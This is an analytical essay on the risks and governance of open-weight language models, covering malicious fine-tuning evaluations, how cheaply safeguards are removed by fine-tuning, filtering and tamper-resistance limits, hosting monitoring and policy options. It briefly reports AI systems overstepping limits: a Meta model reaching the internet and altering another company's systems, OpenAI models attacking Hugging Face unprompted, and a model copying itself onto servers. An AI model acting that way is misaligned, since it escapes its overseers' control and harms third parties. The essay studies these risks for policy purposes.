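When OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, it had to decide how much help to an attacker would be too much. Other developers had usually estimated the danger of an open release by counting how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can change.

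The OpenAI researchers therefore simulated an attack by a skilled group with at least a million dollars' worth of computing, using OpenAI's own training methods on the 120-billion-parameter model. They first trained it to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it noticeably less capable. Then they trained two versions to be as good as possible at a single field, one at biology, with access to a web browser, and the other at hacking.

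The biology tests covered planning, unwritten laboratory know-how and finding mistakes in experimental procedures. The cyber tests used hacking competitions and small simulated networks.

| Compared with | Biology version | Cyber version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed model o3 | One point better on one internal test and worse on the others; similar on average on outside tests | No better on any test |
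| Other open models | Usually the best, by small margins; 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 on outside tests | No comparison |
| Human experts | Better at long written answers, worse at correcting procedures | No measured baseline, but the model failed every simulated network unless it had hints |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two reasons for releasing the models. First, the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the maliciously trained versions stayed below "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Second, on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the maliciously trained gpt-oss, so the release would add little to the biological capability already available.

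Wallace and colleagues probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with other open models, because they didn't give those models the same malicious training as gpt-oss. Their comparison may therefore overstate the risk that gpt-oss adds. But they also admit that they may have underestimated gpt-oss, because their training sets were small and their software tools simple.

The margin was also thin. In July 2025, weeks before the release, OpenAI had started treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The decision to release looks reasonable for that model at that time, but we can infer little from it about models released since. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may reach High if progress continues.

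### Which of the tested models fit at home

Governments tested several stronger open-weight models in 2026, all of them too large for a home machine.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop working attacks on known software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

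British testers got similar results. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

In July the two institutes tested a stronger model, Kimi K3, on a simulated corporate network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so for 20 of them. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack.

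| Model | Weights | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.8 GiB | A PC or laptop with 16 GB of memory |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.8 GiB | An 80 GB data-centre chip, or one of the few million personal machines with enough memory |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Far beyond a home machine's memory | Data-centre servers |
| Kimi K3 | About 1,575 GB at 4.5 bits per weight | Data-centre servers |

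(The Kimi K3 figure follows from its 2.8 trillion parameters, as reported by TechInformed.)

Home models may therefore match these results later, after a lag that is longest on long tasks like the simulated attack. Each attempt could also use up to 100 million tokens, which would probably take a home machine days to process. But home models already have some hacking ability. In Air and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself onto other servers.

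In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever measured. With a lag of a year or more, models that run on home machines would reach comparable ability in spring 2027 at the earliest. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

Biology may take longer, because it depends more on stored knowledge. For example, the smaller of the two gpt-oss models nearly matched the larger on a hard mathematics competition (91.7% against 92.5%) but scored well below it on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 80.1%). A small model can look facts up online, but its searches leave a record with the search engine and the internet provider.

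### Removing safeguards, and attempts to prevent it

Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards at little cost. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who did this to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for under $200. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do it. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models with the safeguards removed, so users don't need the skill to do it themselves.

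Developers can try to make removing a model's refusals pointless by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of safety research for governments, finds that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. That is encouraging for preventing biological misuse, but filtering is much less useful against cyber misuse, because the knowledge that makes a model good at attacking software also makes it good at writing and repairing it.

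The results in biology are mixed so far. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the gpt-oss training data and also cut several ordinary biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of this cut by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained on the full datasets. The two did about equally well on biology, so the cut seems to have made little difference.

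Filtering also has limits for models trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that fine-tuning could quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases. Such models can be small enough to run locally. *AI Goes Off the Grid* gives the example of Evo, a 7-billion-parameter model that can generate new sequences on a high-end desktop.

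Tamper-resistant training tries to make a finished model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. At the training speed given earlier, a gaming card could do 500 steps of 16,000 tokens each on a 30-billion-parameter model in about four hours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so these methods can only make the work harder. They would have to improve a great deal to stop someone willing to spend a weekend on fine-tuning.

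Customers can also strip safeguards from closed models when the provider offers fine-tuning, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights therefore addresses the wrong problem. But the provider of a closed model can inspect the training data, test the result and close the account.

A company that hosts a model can also put filters around it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of OpenAI's latest model rarely refused requests on one biosecurity test when these filters were off. With the filters on, it refused them all, and OpenAI corrected the underlying model before release. A local model has no such filters unless its owner adds them.

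### No host and no rental record

Open weights remove several of these controls even when nobody runs the model at home. Comparing four ways of using a model helps show what local running adds.

| How the person runs it | Who can see the requests | Who can cut the person off | What records others hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | The provider | The provider | Account, payments and often conversations |
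| Open model through a host | The host | That host, though others offer the same weights | Account, payments and often conversations |
| Open model on rented chips | Normally nobody | The company renting out the chips | Account and payments |
| Open model at home | Nobody | Nobody | None of the model's use |

Anthropic's report shows that a company hosting a model can detect possible misuse and act on it. Besides the cyber cases, the company found five cases of biological research that could have helped weapons development, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. It banned the accounts involved. If the scientists had used a local model, Anthropic would not have seen their research.

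Monitoring by a host isn't reliable, though. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the scientists disguised the purpose of their work, and that Anthropic remained unsure of their aims. One criminal group in Anthropic's report used a stolen access key for about three weeks, so the account records would have pointed to one of the group's victims.

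Local running probably adds little to the risk from a government or a well-funded gang, which can buy its own server or rent chips through a front company. It matters more for a person acting alone, who has less money and fewer ways to hide a rental. But that person has to use a weaker model, because the strongest open models need a server.

Running a model locally hides the user's conversation with it, but not the other steps of an attack. Someone making a biological weapon would still need equipment and materials, and many companies that make DNA to order screen what customers ask for. A cyberattack has to reach the victim's network, where defenders may notice it. Investigators do lose the early warning that a company hosting the model could have given them, and the records that might have helped them find the attacker afterwards.

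### Who has misused local models

Many people want to break into computers, as Anthropic's cases show, but most of them want money or information. Criminals who live on ransom payments have little to gain from destroying the economy they depend on. Very few people want to cause an epidemic, which could also kill their own supporters. The small number of people who want a catastrophe is the main reason to doubt the fifth premise, particularly for biology, but a single competent person or group could be enough to cause one.

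The risk of catastrophic misuse depends little on how many people run local models today, because someone planning mass harm could download a model in minutes. The model would mainly give them knowledge and technical skill. They would still need the other things on Zhang's list of what attackers require, including organization, infrastructure, money and time.

The clearest documented harm from open weights is AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it. Many such models run on a gaming PC. This is strong evidence that people will modify open models to do terrible things, but making images takes far less skill than making a weapon.

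Several well-known cases of AI-assisted hacking turn out not to involve local running by criminals:

- APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used malware that asked a language model for commands. Google found that it sent its requests to a model hosted by Hugging Face.
- Criminals advertised a tool called Xanthorox as "self-hosted". Google discovered that it actually ran on commercial products, including Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*.
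- The security company ESET at first took PromptLock for active AI-powered ransomware. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* explains that university researchers had built it as a demonstration.

The Xanthorox case suggests that some criminals still preferred commercial models despite the risk of losing access. That preference could change as local models improve or providers get better at catching misuse.

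The record is also biased, because providers can see and report misuse of their own models, but nobody can do this for a model running offline. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models hadn't happened yet, and warned against taking this as evidence of safety. The warning is right about future, more capable models. But a catastrophe would be hard to miss, so the absence of one does show that the models available so far haven't made it easy to cause one. Smaller crimes are easier to miss, so the lack of reports about them is much weaker evidence.

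### Whether defences will be ready

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. AISI estimates that the largest open models take four to seven months to catch up in cyber capability. Models that run at home probably take a year or more.

A year is a long time for a software company fixing a known flaw, but much less so for a hospital that depends on old machines nobody updates. Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard them all, and cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage in the short term. AI can also speed up attackers' work. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until it went undetected.

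But defenders can use the same models. In July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off OpenAI's models, which had tried to hack into the company on their own, according to The Decoder. Defenders at a large company can also run far more copies of a model than one attacker with a gaming PC, and they can use stronger closed models. This is a good reason to doubt the sixth premise for attacks run from home machines, at least where the target has a competent security team.

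Biological defences take longer to deploy than software fixes, which can reach millions of computers in a day. A new vaccine needs testing, manufacturing and distribution. Early detection, stocks of protective equipment and screening of DNA orders would all help, including against natural outbreaks or attackers who don't use AI. But few of these defences can be ready in the year or so before a frontier capability reaches home machines, so governments would have to start preparing them before they know that a model is dangerous.

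### Marginal risk and a rising baseline

People who favour open releases often reply that dangerous information is already available, and that the right question is how much one more model adds. Zhang traces this idea of marginal risk to work by Kapoor and colleagues in 2024. It can be written as

**marginal risk = risk with the release − risk from what people could already use**

This test makes sense for a single release decision. If a model gives the same answers as a textbook and three older models, withholding it protects nobody and loses its benefits. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning when it released gpt-oss.

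Each release becomes part of what people can already use, and so part of the baseline for judging the next one. On SecureBio's tests, the maliciously trained gpt-oss was 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1. If five releases each scored 4 points above the last, the baseline would rise by 20 points, even though every developer could truthfully say its own model added little. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

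The marginal risk of a home model also depends on the baseline. A closed model of equal ability has a provider that can refuse requests and ban users, and running a model at home removes that control. Compared with a larger open model of equal ability, a home model removes the need to rent a server. Comparing only test scores would leave out these differences and put the marginal risk at zero in both cases.

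An absolute limit would avoid these problems, but somebody would have to decide what it should be. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) noted in November that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

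## Governing open-weight releases

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, both the developer and the governments that regulate it lose most of their control over the model. Governments can still regulate websites that host the weights, companies that sell services built on them, and chip makers, but few rules made after release affect copies on home computers. For models small enough to run at home, the most important decision is therefore whether to publish the weights.

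### The release decision

To make a good decision about releasing a model's weights, a developer has to find out what other people could turn the model into. Testing only the released version doesn't show this, because its safety training is easy to undo. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites researchers who undid a closed model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's service, for less than $0.20.

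A realistic test imitates what a misuser would do, including the kind of malicious fine-tuning that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss, and compares the results with a limit that the developer set beforehand. The limit needs a safety margin because the developer of an open-weight model decides only once whether to release it, and people will still have the file years later, when they have better methods and tools. A model that falls just short of a dangerous level in 2026 could reach that level in 2028 without a new release. The developer of a closed model can repeat its tests when somebody finds a better fine-tuning method, and restrict the model if the new results are worse.

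Staged release gives a developer more evidence before it publishes a model's weights, which it cannot undo. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting in February with a version of about 124 million parameters and ending in November with the full 1.5 billion. A developer today could first offer a model on its own servers, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only if neither step revealed a serious problem.

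Each stage of a release has to last long enough for the developer to learn from it. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. Eleven days is very little time to notice misuse, investigate it and reconsider publishing the weights. Small models often have a longer, unplanned trial, because many are distilled from larger models that people have already used online for months. That use provides some evidence about the smaller model, but not about what someone could do after fine-tuning it for misuse.

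Özcan and colleagues propose that a model become more open only when there is credible evidence that its developer or others can control the risks. In July 2025 they found no common standard for this, so one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They also criticized Meta for publishing its latest Llama models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, which didn't commit Meta to publishing one.

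### What governments require before release

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate a model that poses what it calls systemic risk, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce the risks they find, whether or not the weights are public. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to match the skill of a realistic misuser when testing, and not to release a model whose systemic risks they judge unacceptable. If an open-weight model falls below the systemic-risk level, its developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but doesn't have to test for dangerous capabilities.

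No U.S. federal law requires such tests. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary 30-day review before release but gave the government no power to block a model, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. The review covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to people quoted in Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalized the details in August but hasn't published them.

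The exemption gives companies an odd incentive to publish a model's weights, which they can't undo, to avoid a review the model would otherwise need. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. During testing, version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta was planning in August to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publication should excuse it from the same tests.

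California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. It doesn't set a level of risk at which they must withhold the weights.

China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to both open and closed models. According to Özcan and colleagues, the rules focus on matters such as content control and intellectual property, and much less on testing for unexpected abilities. The government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials haven't considered any release so far, including Kimi K3, an unacceptable risk. Webster thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests might change this, but doubts that fear of dissidents will, because people in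 China can hardly reach a large audience online without identifying themselves. According to Sharma, Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of Chinese laboratories' most advanced models.

### Why training-compute thresholds miss small models

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law starts at 10²⁶. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. For the version with 32 billion parameters, the earlier rule of 6 operations per parameter per token gives

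**6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations**

which is below both thresholds. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count, so the total is often far lower.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of EU threshold | Share of California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 8 billion | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 17% | 1.7% |
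| Dense, 32 billion | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 69% | 6.9% |
| Mixture-of-experts, 35 billion | 3 billion | 36 trillion | 6.5 × 10²³ | 6.5% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 3% |

Kimi K2, which needs a server, is also well below the EU threshold. A 32-billion-parameter model would reach that threshold if it were trained on about 52 trillion tokens, so some future home models may cross it. None is likely to reach California's threshold soon, since that would take about 520 trillion tokens.

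The thresholds were meant to identify the most capable models of their time, and they did this fairly well when the largest training runs produced the best models. But small models keep matching older frontier models with far less compute. Compute for frontier training has been doubling about every six months, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. This would spare less advanced developers unnecessary work, but it would also leave models that run on home devices even further below the threshold.

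Distillation weakens the measure further because much of a student model's ability comes from the computation used to train its teacher. The AI Act's preamble counts the generation of synthetic training data, so a developer should include the computation used to generate the teacher's answers, but this adds little. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, so a teacher with 100 billion active parameters could generate a trillion tokens with 2 × 10²³ operations, only 3% of what it took to train the 32-billion-parameter model. The preamble doesn't mention the far larger amount of computation used to train the teacher.

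A law could instead consider whether a model was distilled from another model. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. If a rented chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training the 32-billion-parameter model would cost about $10 million, which is above that threshold. However, it is difficult to prove where a model's training data came from. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of using distillation from one of Anthropic's leading models to train Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). A regulator would have to settle disputes like this before it knew whether the rule applied.

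Users can also make up for modest training by running a model for longer. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass would take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries many times. A home user can supply the extra computing by leaving a PC running all night, and no training threshold would count this computing.

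### Thresholds based on capability

A rule could apply to any model that can do something dangerous, regardless of how much computing was used to train it. The White House review works roughly this way, since it depends on performance in hacking tests. But its threshold is state-of-the-art ability, which rises with every new frontier model. Even if the review covered open weights, a home model a year behind the frontier would never meet that threshold, yet it could still become able to do serious damage. Home models need a fixed threshold, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a known pathogen.

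The AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission could therefore require the developer of a 30-billion-parameter model to do the full set of tests, but it would first have to notice that the model was dangerous.

Testing every public model would be impossible, since Hugging Face hosted more than two million by 2025. But most are versions of a much smaller number of base models. If developers test a base model after trying to make it dangerous, the results cover most of what other people's fine-tuning could do to it. A regulator could use cheap general benchmarks to choose which base models need the expensive tests, perhaps starting with any that score at least as high as the weakest model known to have crossed the limit.

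Capability tests also have weaknesses. A developer that wants to release its model has a reason not to search hard for dangerous abilities, so outside testers would need access to the weights and enough time. There also has to be an agreed limit on those abilities. Compute thresholds are easier for companies to apply, but according to Ansari's hardware study, regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have still relied on developers' own figures. Compute is still useful as an early warning about the largest training runs, before there is a finished model to test.

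### Duties on hosting sites

MacCarthy wants safety reviews to be backed by a ban on models that fail. The usual objection is that criminals would download a banned model anyway, which MacCarthy compares to saying that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. MacCarthy replies that people would need either a platform such as Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company to run them, and that US law can reach both.

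This argument is good for Kimi K3 but weaker for a model that fits on a gaming PC. The PC's owner doesn't need a cloud company and can get the file over BitTorrent or from a friend's USB stick. As with other removals, a ban would mainly keep the model from casual users and businesses.

Hosting sites could do more if their duty applied before a model is listed. A site might refuse to list a new base model until its developer had posted the results of realistic misuse tests. This would affect perhaps a few dozen important releases a year, and it would delay them before thousands of people had copies. Developers could move to a site in another country, but they would lose the audience that makes Hugging Face attractive.

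To limit the spread of Chinese models, the US government has considered making American companies liable for hosting them. Sharma reports that it was weighing an executive order to do this, along with trade restrictions on Moonshot. The restrictions Congress has passed apply only to the government's own purchases and systems. For example, the Pentagon had 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models. Sharma doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful.

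The First Amendment may limit the US government's power to restrict open-weight releases. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include the protections that speech would get. Restrictions may also be hard to enforce. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes how the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and failed because people could copy the code.

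Governments have far more control over models that stay on a company's servers than over models people have downloaded. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all its customers, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. An order to Alibaba could not disable the copies of Qwen on people's laptops.

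### Liability for distributors and users

Making companies pay for harm could encourage them to be careful without a regulator approving each release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software as a product, so a person harmed by a defect doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. It covers companies that sell products built on open-weight models and those that substantially modify a model and sell the result.

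Most home users get their models free, and the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is unclear whether large developers qualify for this exemption. Alibaba charges nothing for Qwen, but Sharma describes the free release as a way to bring customers to Alibaba Cloud, which a court might consider commercial. A victim would still have to show that the model was defective, which would be difficult if a criminal had deliberately removed its safeguards.

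People are already responsible for what they do with a local model. Sending fake invoices is fraud whether a local or a hosted model wrote them. Liability covers home use in principle, but the police have to find the user without a provider's records. Liability also does little to deter someone who wants to kill thousands of people and may not expect to survive, and no court could make that person pay for the damage.

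*AI Goes Off the Grid* recommends a "safe harbour" that protects developers and users who act responsibly from lawsuits over harm they couldn't reasonably have prevented. To qualify, a developer would have to document what the model can do, look for foreseeable risks and protect the model against prompts designed to get round its safety training. Users would have to follow the developer's safety guidelines and take reasonable precautions. The idea comes partly from Ohio, where a company sued over a data breach can defend itself by showing that it had reasonable security.

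A safe harbour encourages developers to test their models without driving unsafe developers underground. But the protection matters only if developers would otherwise face a real risk of losing in court, which is so far uncertain. Its value also depends on who sets the standard. A California bill, SB 813, would have left this to private organizations approved by the state's attorney general. *AI Goes Off the Grid* asks whether large technology companies would dominate these organizations, and who would be liable if one overlooked a danger. For open weights, a weak standard would be worse than none because it would protect developers from lawsuits over models that nobody could recall.

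### Controls built into chips

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the most developed case for moving control from models to hardware. It starts from countries that can't train their own models. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those have data centres with graphics chips, which leaves much of the world dependent on open weights for any AI it can control. Gomes argues that if rich countries restrict open weights, people will turn to unofficial copies, foreign providers and smuggled chips, and nobody will supervise their use. Chips are a better target because they are physical objects and very few companies make the advanced ones.

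One design, called FlexHEG, puts a second processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. The processor checks what the chip is doing and can prove, for example, that a training run stayed below a certain size, without revealing the model. Gomes proposes three rules to start with:

- Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- The most capable models run only on registered machines, so that nobody can secretly copy them.
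- Chips regularly confirm that they are following the rules, and lose some of their abilities if they don't.

A chip without an internet connection could use a licence that it checks by itself and that the owner renews from time to time.

These rules suit data centres much better than homes. A four-hour fine-tuning run on a gaming card, like the one described earlier, uses 8 million tokens. For a 30-billion-parameter model, that comes to

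**6 × 30 billion × 8 million ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations**

which is about 70,000 times below 10²³, the level at which the EU starts treating a model as general-purpose. If chips recorded every job of that size, they would probably record an evening of video games as well. The rule about registered machines wouldn't help either, because it covers models at the current frontier, and the developer of an open-weight model has already allowed everyone to copy it.

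Hardware controls are also years away. Ansari's hardware study rates 20 controls by how close they are to being usable. Counting operations on the chip, proving how a model was trained and switching chips off remotely all still need research and development. The study cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become common enough. If work began now, that would be between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If owners replace a fifth of their remaining old gaming cards each year, about 40% of those cards would still be in use four years after all new ones started to include the controls.

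The controls that already work, such as cloud billing records, export controls, inspections and power monitoring, apply to large sites. Training one large model, BLOOM, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. A gaming PC that runs a model for two hours uses less than one kilowatt-hour, and the electricity meter can't show whether the owner was chatting with a model or playing a game.

An off-switch is the one chip control that could clearly stop a home machine from running a model. It would disable the whole card when its licence ran out, so it wouldn't need to recognize the model. The circuits would be cheap. One design's 10,000 small security blocks would together take up less than 1% of a large Nvidia chip. But millions of people would then own computers that a government or manufacturer could turn off, and local models would be much less useful during an outage or under censorship. Gomes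 acknowledges that officials could abuse such powers, and proposes requiring approval from several governments for a shutdown, public logs, outside audits, and rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them.

### Controls on running a model

Rules could also apply when people use a model instead of when a developer trains it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or limit model use, and finds that the technology for 15 of them is already commercially deployed. This assessment applies to commercial providers, however, and Ansari treats models run on people's own devices as a gap in coverage. Ansari also finds that fine-tuning removes any controls inside the model.

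Ansari considers separately whether the developer, the company running the model, the user or somebody who fine-tunes it might try to defeat a control. Most controls rely on the company running the model to cooperate and watch for bad users. At home, the user runs the model and can also fine-tune it, so there is nobody else to cooperate with the regulator. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), published by the law and economics blog *Truth on the Market*, recommends looking to the firms that provide access to models, and this approach has the same difficulty.

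*AI Goes Off the Grid* assumes that users will be in charge and proposes safeguards they could choose for themselves. One is the "ethical runtime environment", optional safety software around a local model. A parent could use it to limit what the model discusses with a child, and a researcher working on a sensitive subject could use it to log the model's answers. The software could also warn owners if somebody had secretly tampered with their model. The paper also proposes that open-source communities voluntarily label AI-made content and monitor public projects for dangerous ones, much as they already look for security flaws.

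These protections could prevent a good deal of accidental harm with few drawbacks, and Ollama or LM Studio could turn them on by default. They wouldn't stop people determined to misuse a model, who can turn the protections off and work in private.

### Privacy and the right to compute

Going beyond voluntary tools would mean monitoring people's computers. *AI Goes Off the Grid* points out that authorities can't otherwise tell whether someone is using a local model to analyze private records or make harmful fakes. The paper argues that such monitoring is impractical and would violate people's rights. This is a strong objection because most of the people monitored would be innocent. Even if 1,000 of 3 million users were planning mass harm with local models, checking everyone would mean inspecting about 3,000 harmless users for each dangerous one.

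Governments could instead limit who may own powerful computers. Past rules of this kind applied to much larger systems. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that threshold would take a million gaming cards, each performing 100 trillion operations a second. A limit low enough to affect models of 30 to 40 billion parameters would have to cover at least 17 million devices, and closer to 90 million if it included PCs that can run mixture-of-experts models slowly. Most owners bought these devices for games or ordinary work.

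Some US states are moving the other way. Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, protects people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. To restrict this, the state government must show that the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Preventing a pandemic would surely qualify, but a general limit on gaming PCs would probably fail because it would affect so many people who pose no danger.

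The law doesn't protect crimes committed with a computer, and it can't override federal law. It also doesn't stop California or the EU from requiring tests before a developer publishes weights. It mainly blocks the controls that would intrude most on home users, and few governments are seriously considering those.

### Restriction, openness and adaptation

The case for restricting dangerous releases is that models are easier to control before release than after. The few dozen developers who make the models that matter can test them and withhold the most dangerous, but nobody can supervise millions of owners afterwards. Anthropic takes a moderate version of this position. It opposes banning open-weight models as a category but wants safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. It also wants to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments and stop large-scale distillation.

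Anthropic and OpenAI stand to benefit commercially from more scrutiny of their open competitors, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out of closed laboratories. That is a reason to have independent testers set the limits, but the danger is no less real. A bigger problem is that one developer's restraint achieves little if another publishes an equally capable model. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), so American rules alone can't keep dangerous models off home machines. MacCarthy wants the US to negotiate common rules with China and to make safety tests a condition of selling any model in the American market.

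Supporters of open releases favor targeting misuse itself. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organizations backed a letter against broad restrictions. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open models to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet and many US government systems. Just Security argues that shutting down American open models would send users to Chinese ones without slowing China.

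For models that can't help much with mass harm, this position seems right. The benefits in privacy, independence and cost are large, and existing laws cover fraud and theft reasonably well. The argument is weaker for a model that could help somebody start an epidemic. Governing its use would require a host that can refuse or report requests, and a model run locally has no such host. Punishing the user afterwards wouldn't undo the deaths. Hedlin's suggestion that the US develop safer open models is more promising, but it works only if those models are good enough that people choose them, and if they are safe because they lack dangerous capabilities.

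Another approach assumes that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, proposed in 2025 that governments use "adaptation buffers" to give society a chance to prepare. A buffer is the time between a frontier model first gaining a capability and that capability becoming widely available. Toner argues that preventing the spread altogether gets harder as costs fall, and would eventually require very intrusive controls.

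The buffer for home machines is about as long as the capability lag, roughly a year or more. It is only four to seven months for hacking capabilities in the largest open models, which need servers, so defenders worried about criminal groups should plan for the shorter period.

People can use a buffer only if they know it has started. Frontier developers and government testers would have to announce new dangerous capabilities quickly, in enough detail for hospitals, software companies and DNA manufacturers to respond. The unpublished White House framework is a poor start, because outsiders can't tell which results would lead to a warning.

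A year may be too short to prepare for a new disease. Anthropic worries that attackers will have a strong advantage in biology because defending against pandemic-level viruses could take several years even in the best case. It still wants tests before release to settle the question. If the defences take three years and the home lag is one, developers would have to keep such a model's weights private for two more years. Restricting releases therefore complements preparing defences, although Toner presents adaptation as an alternative to stopping the spread.
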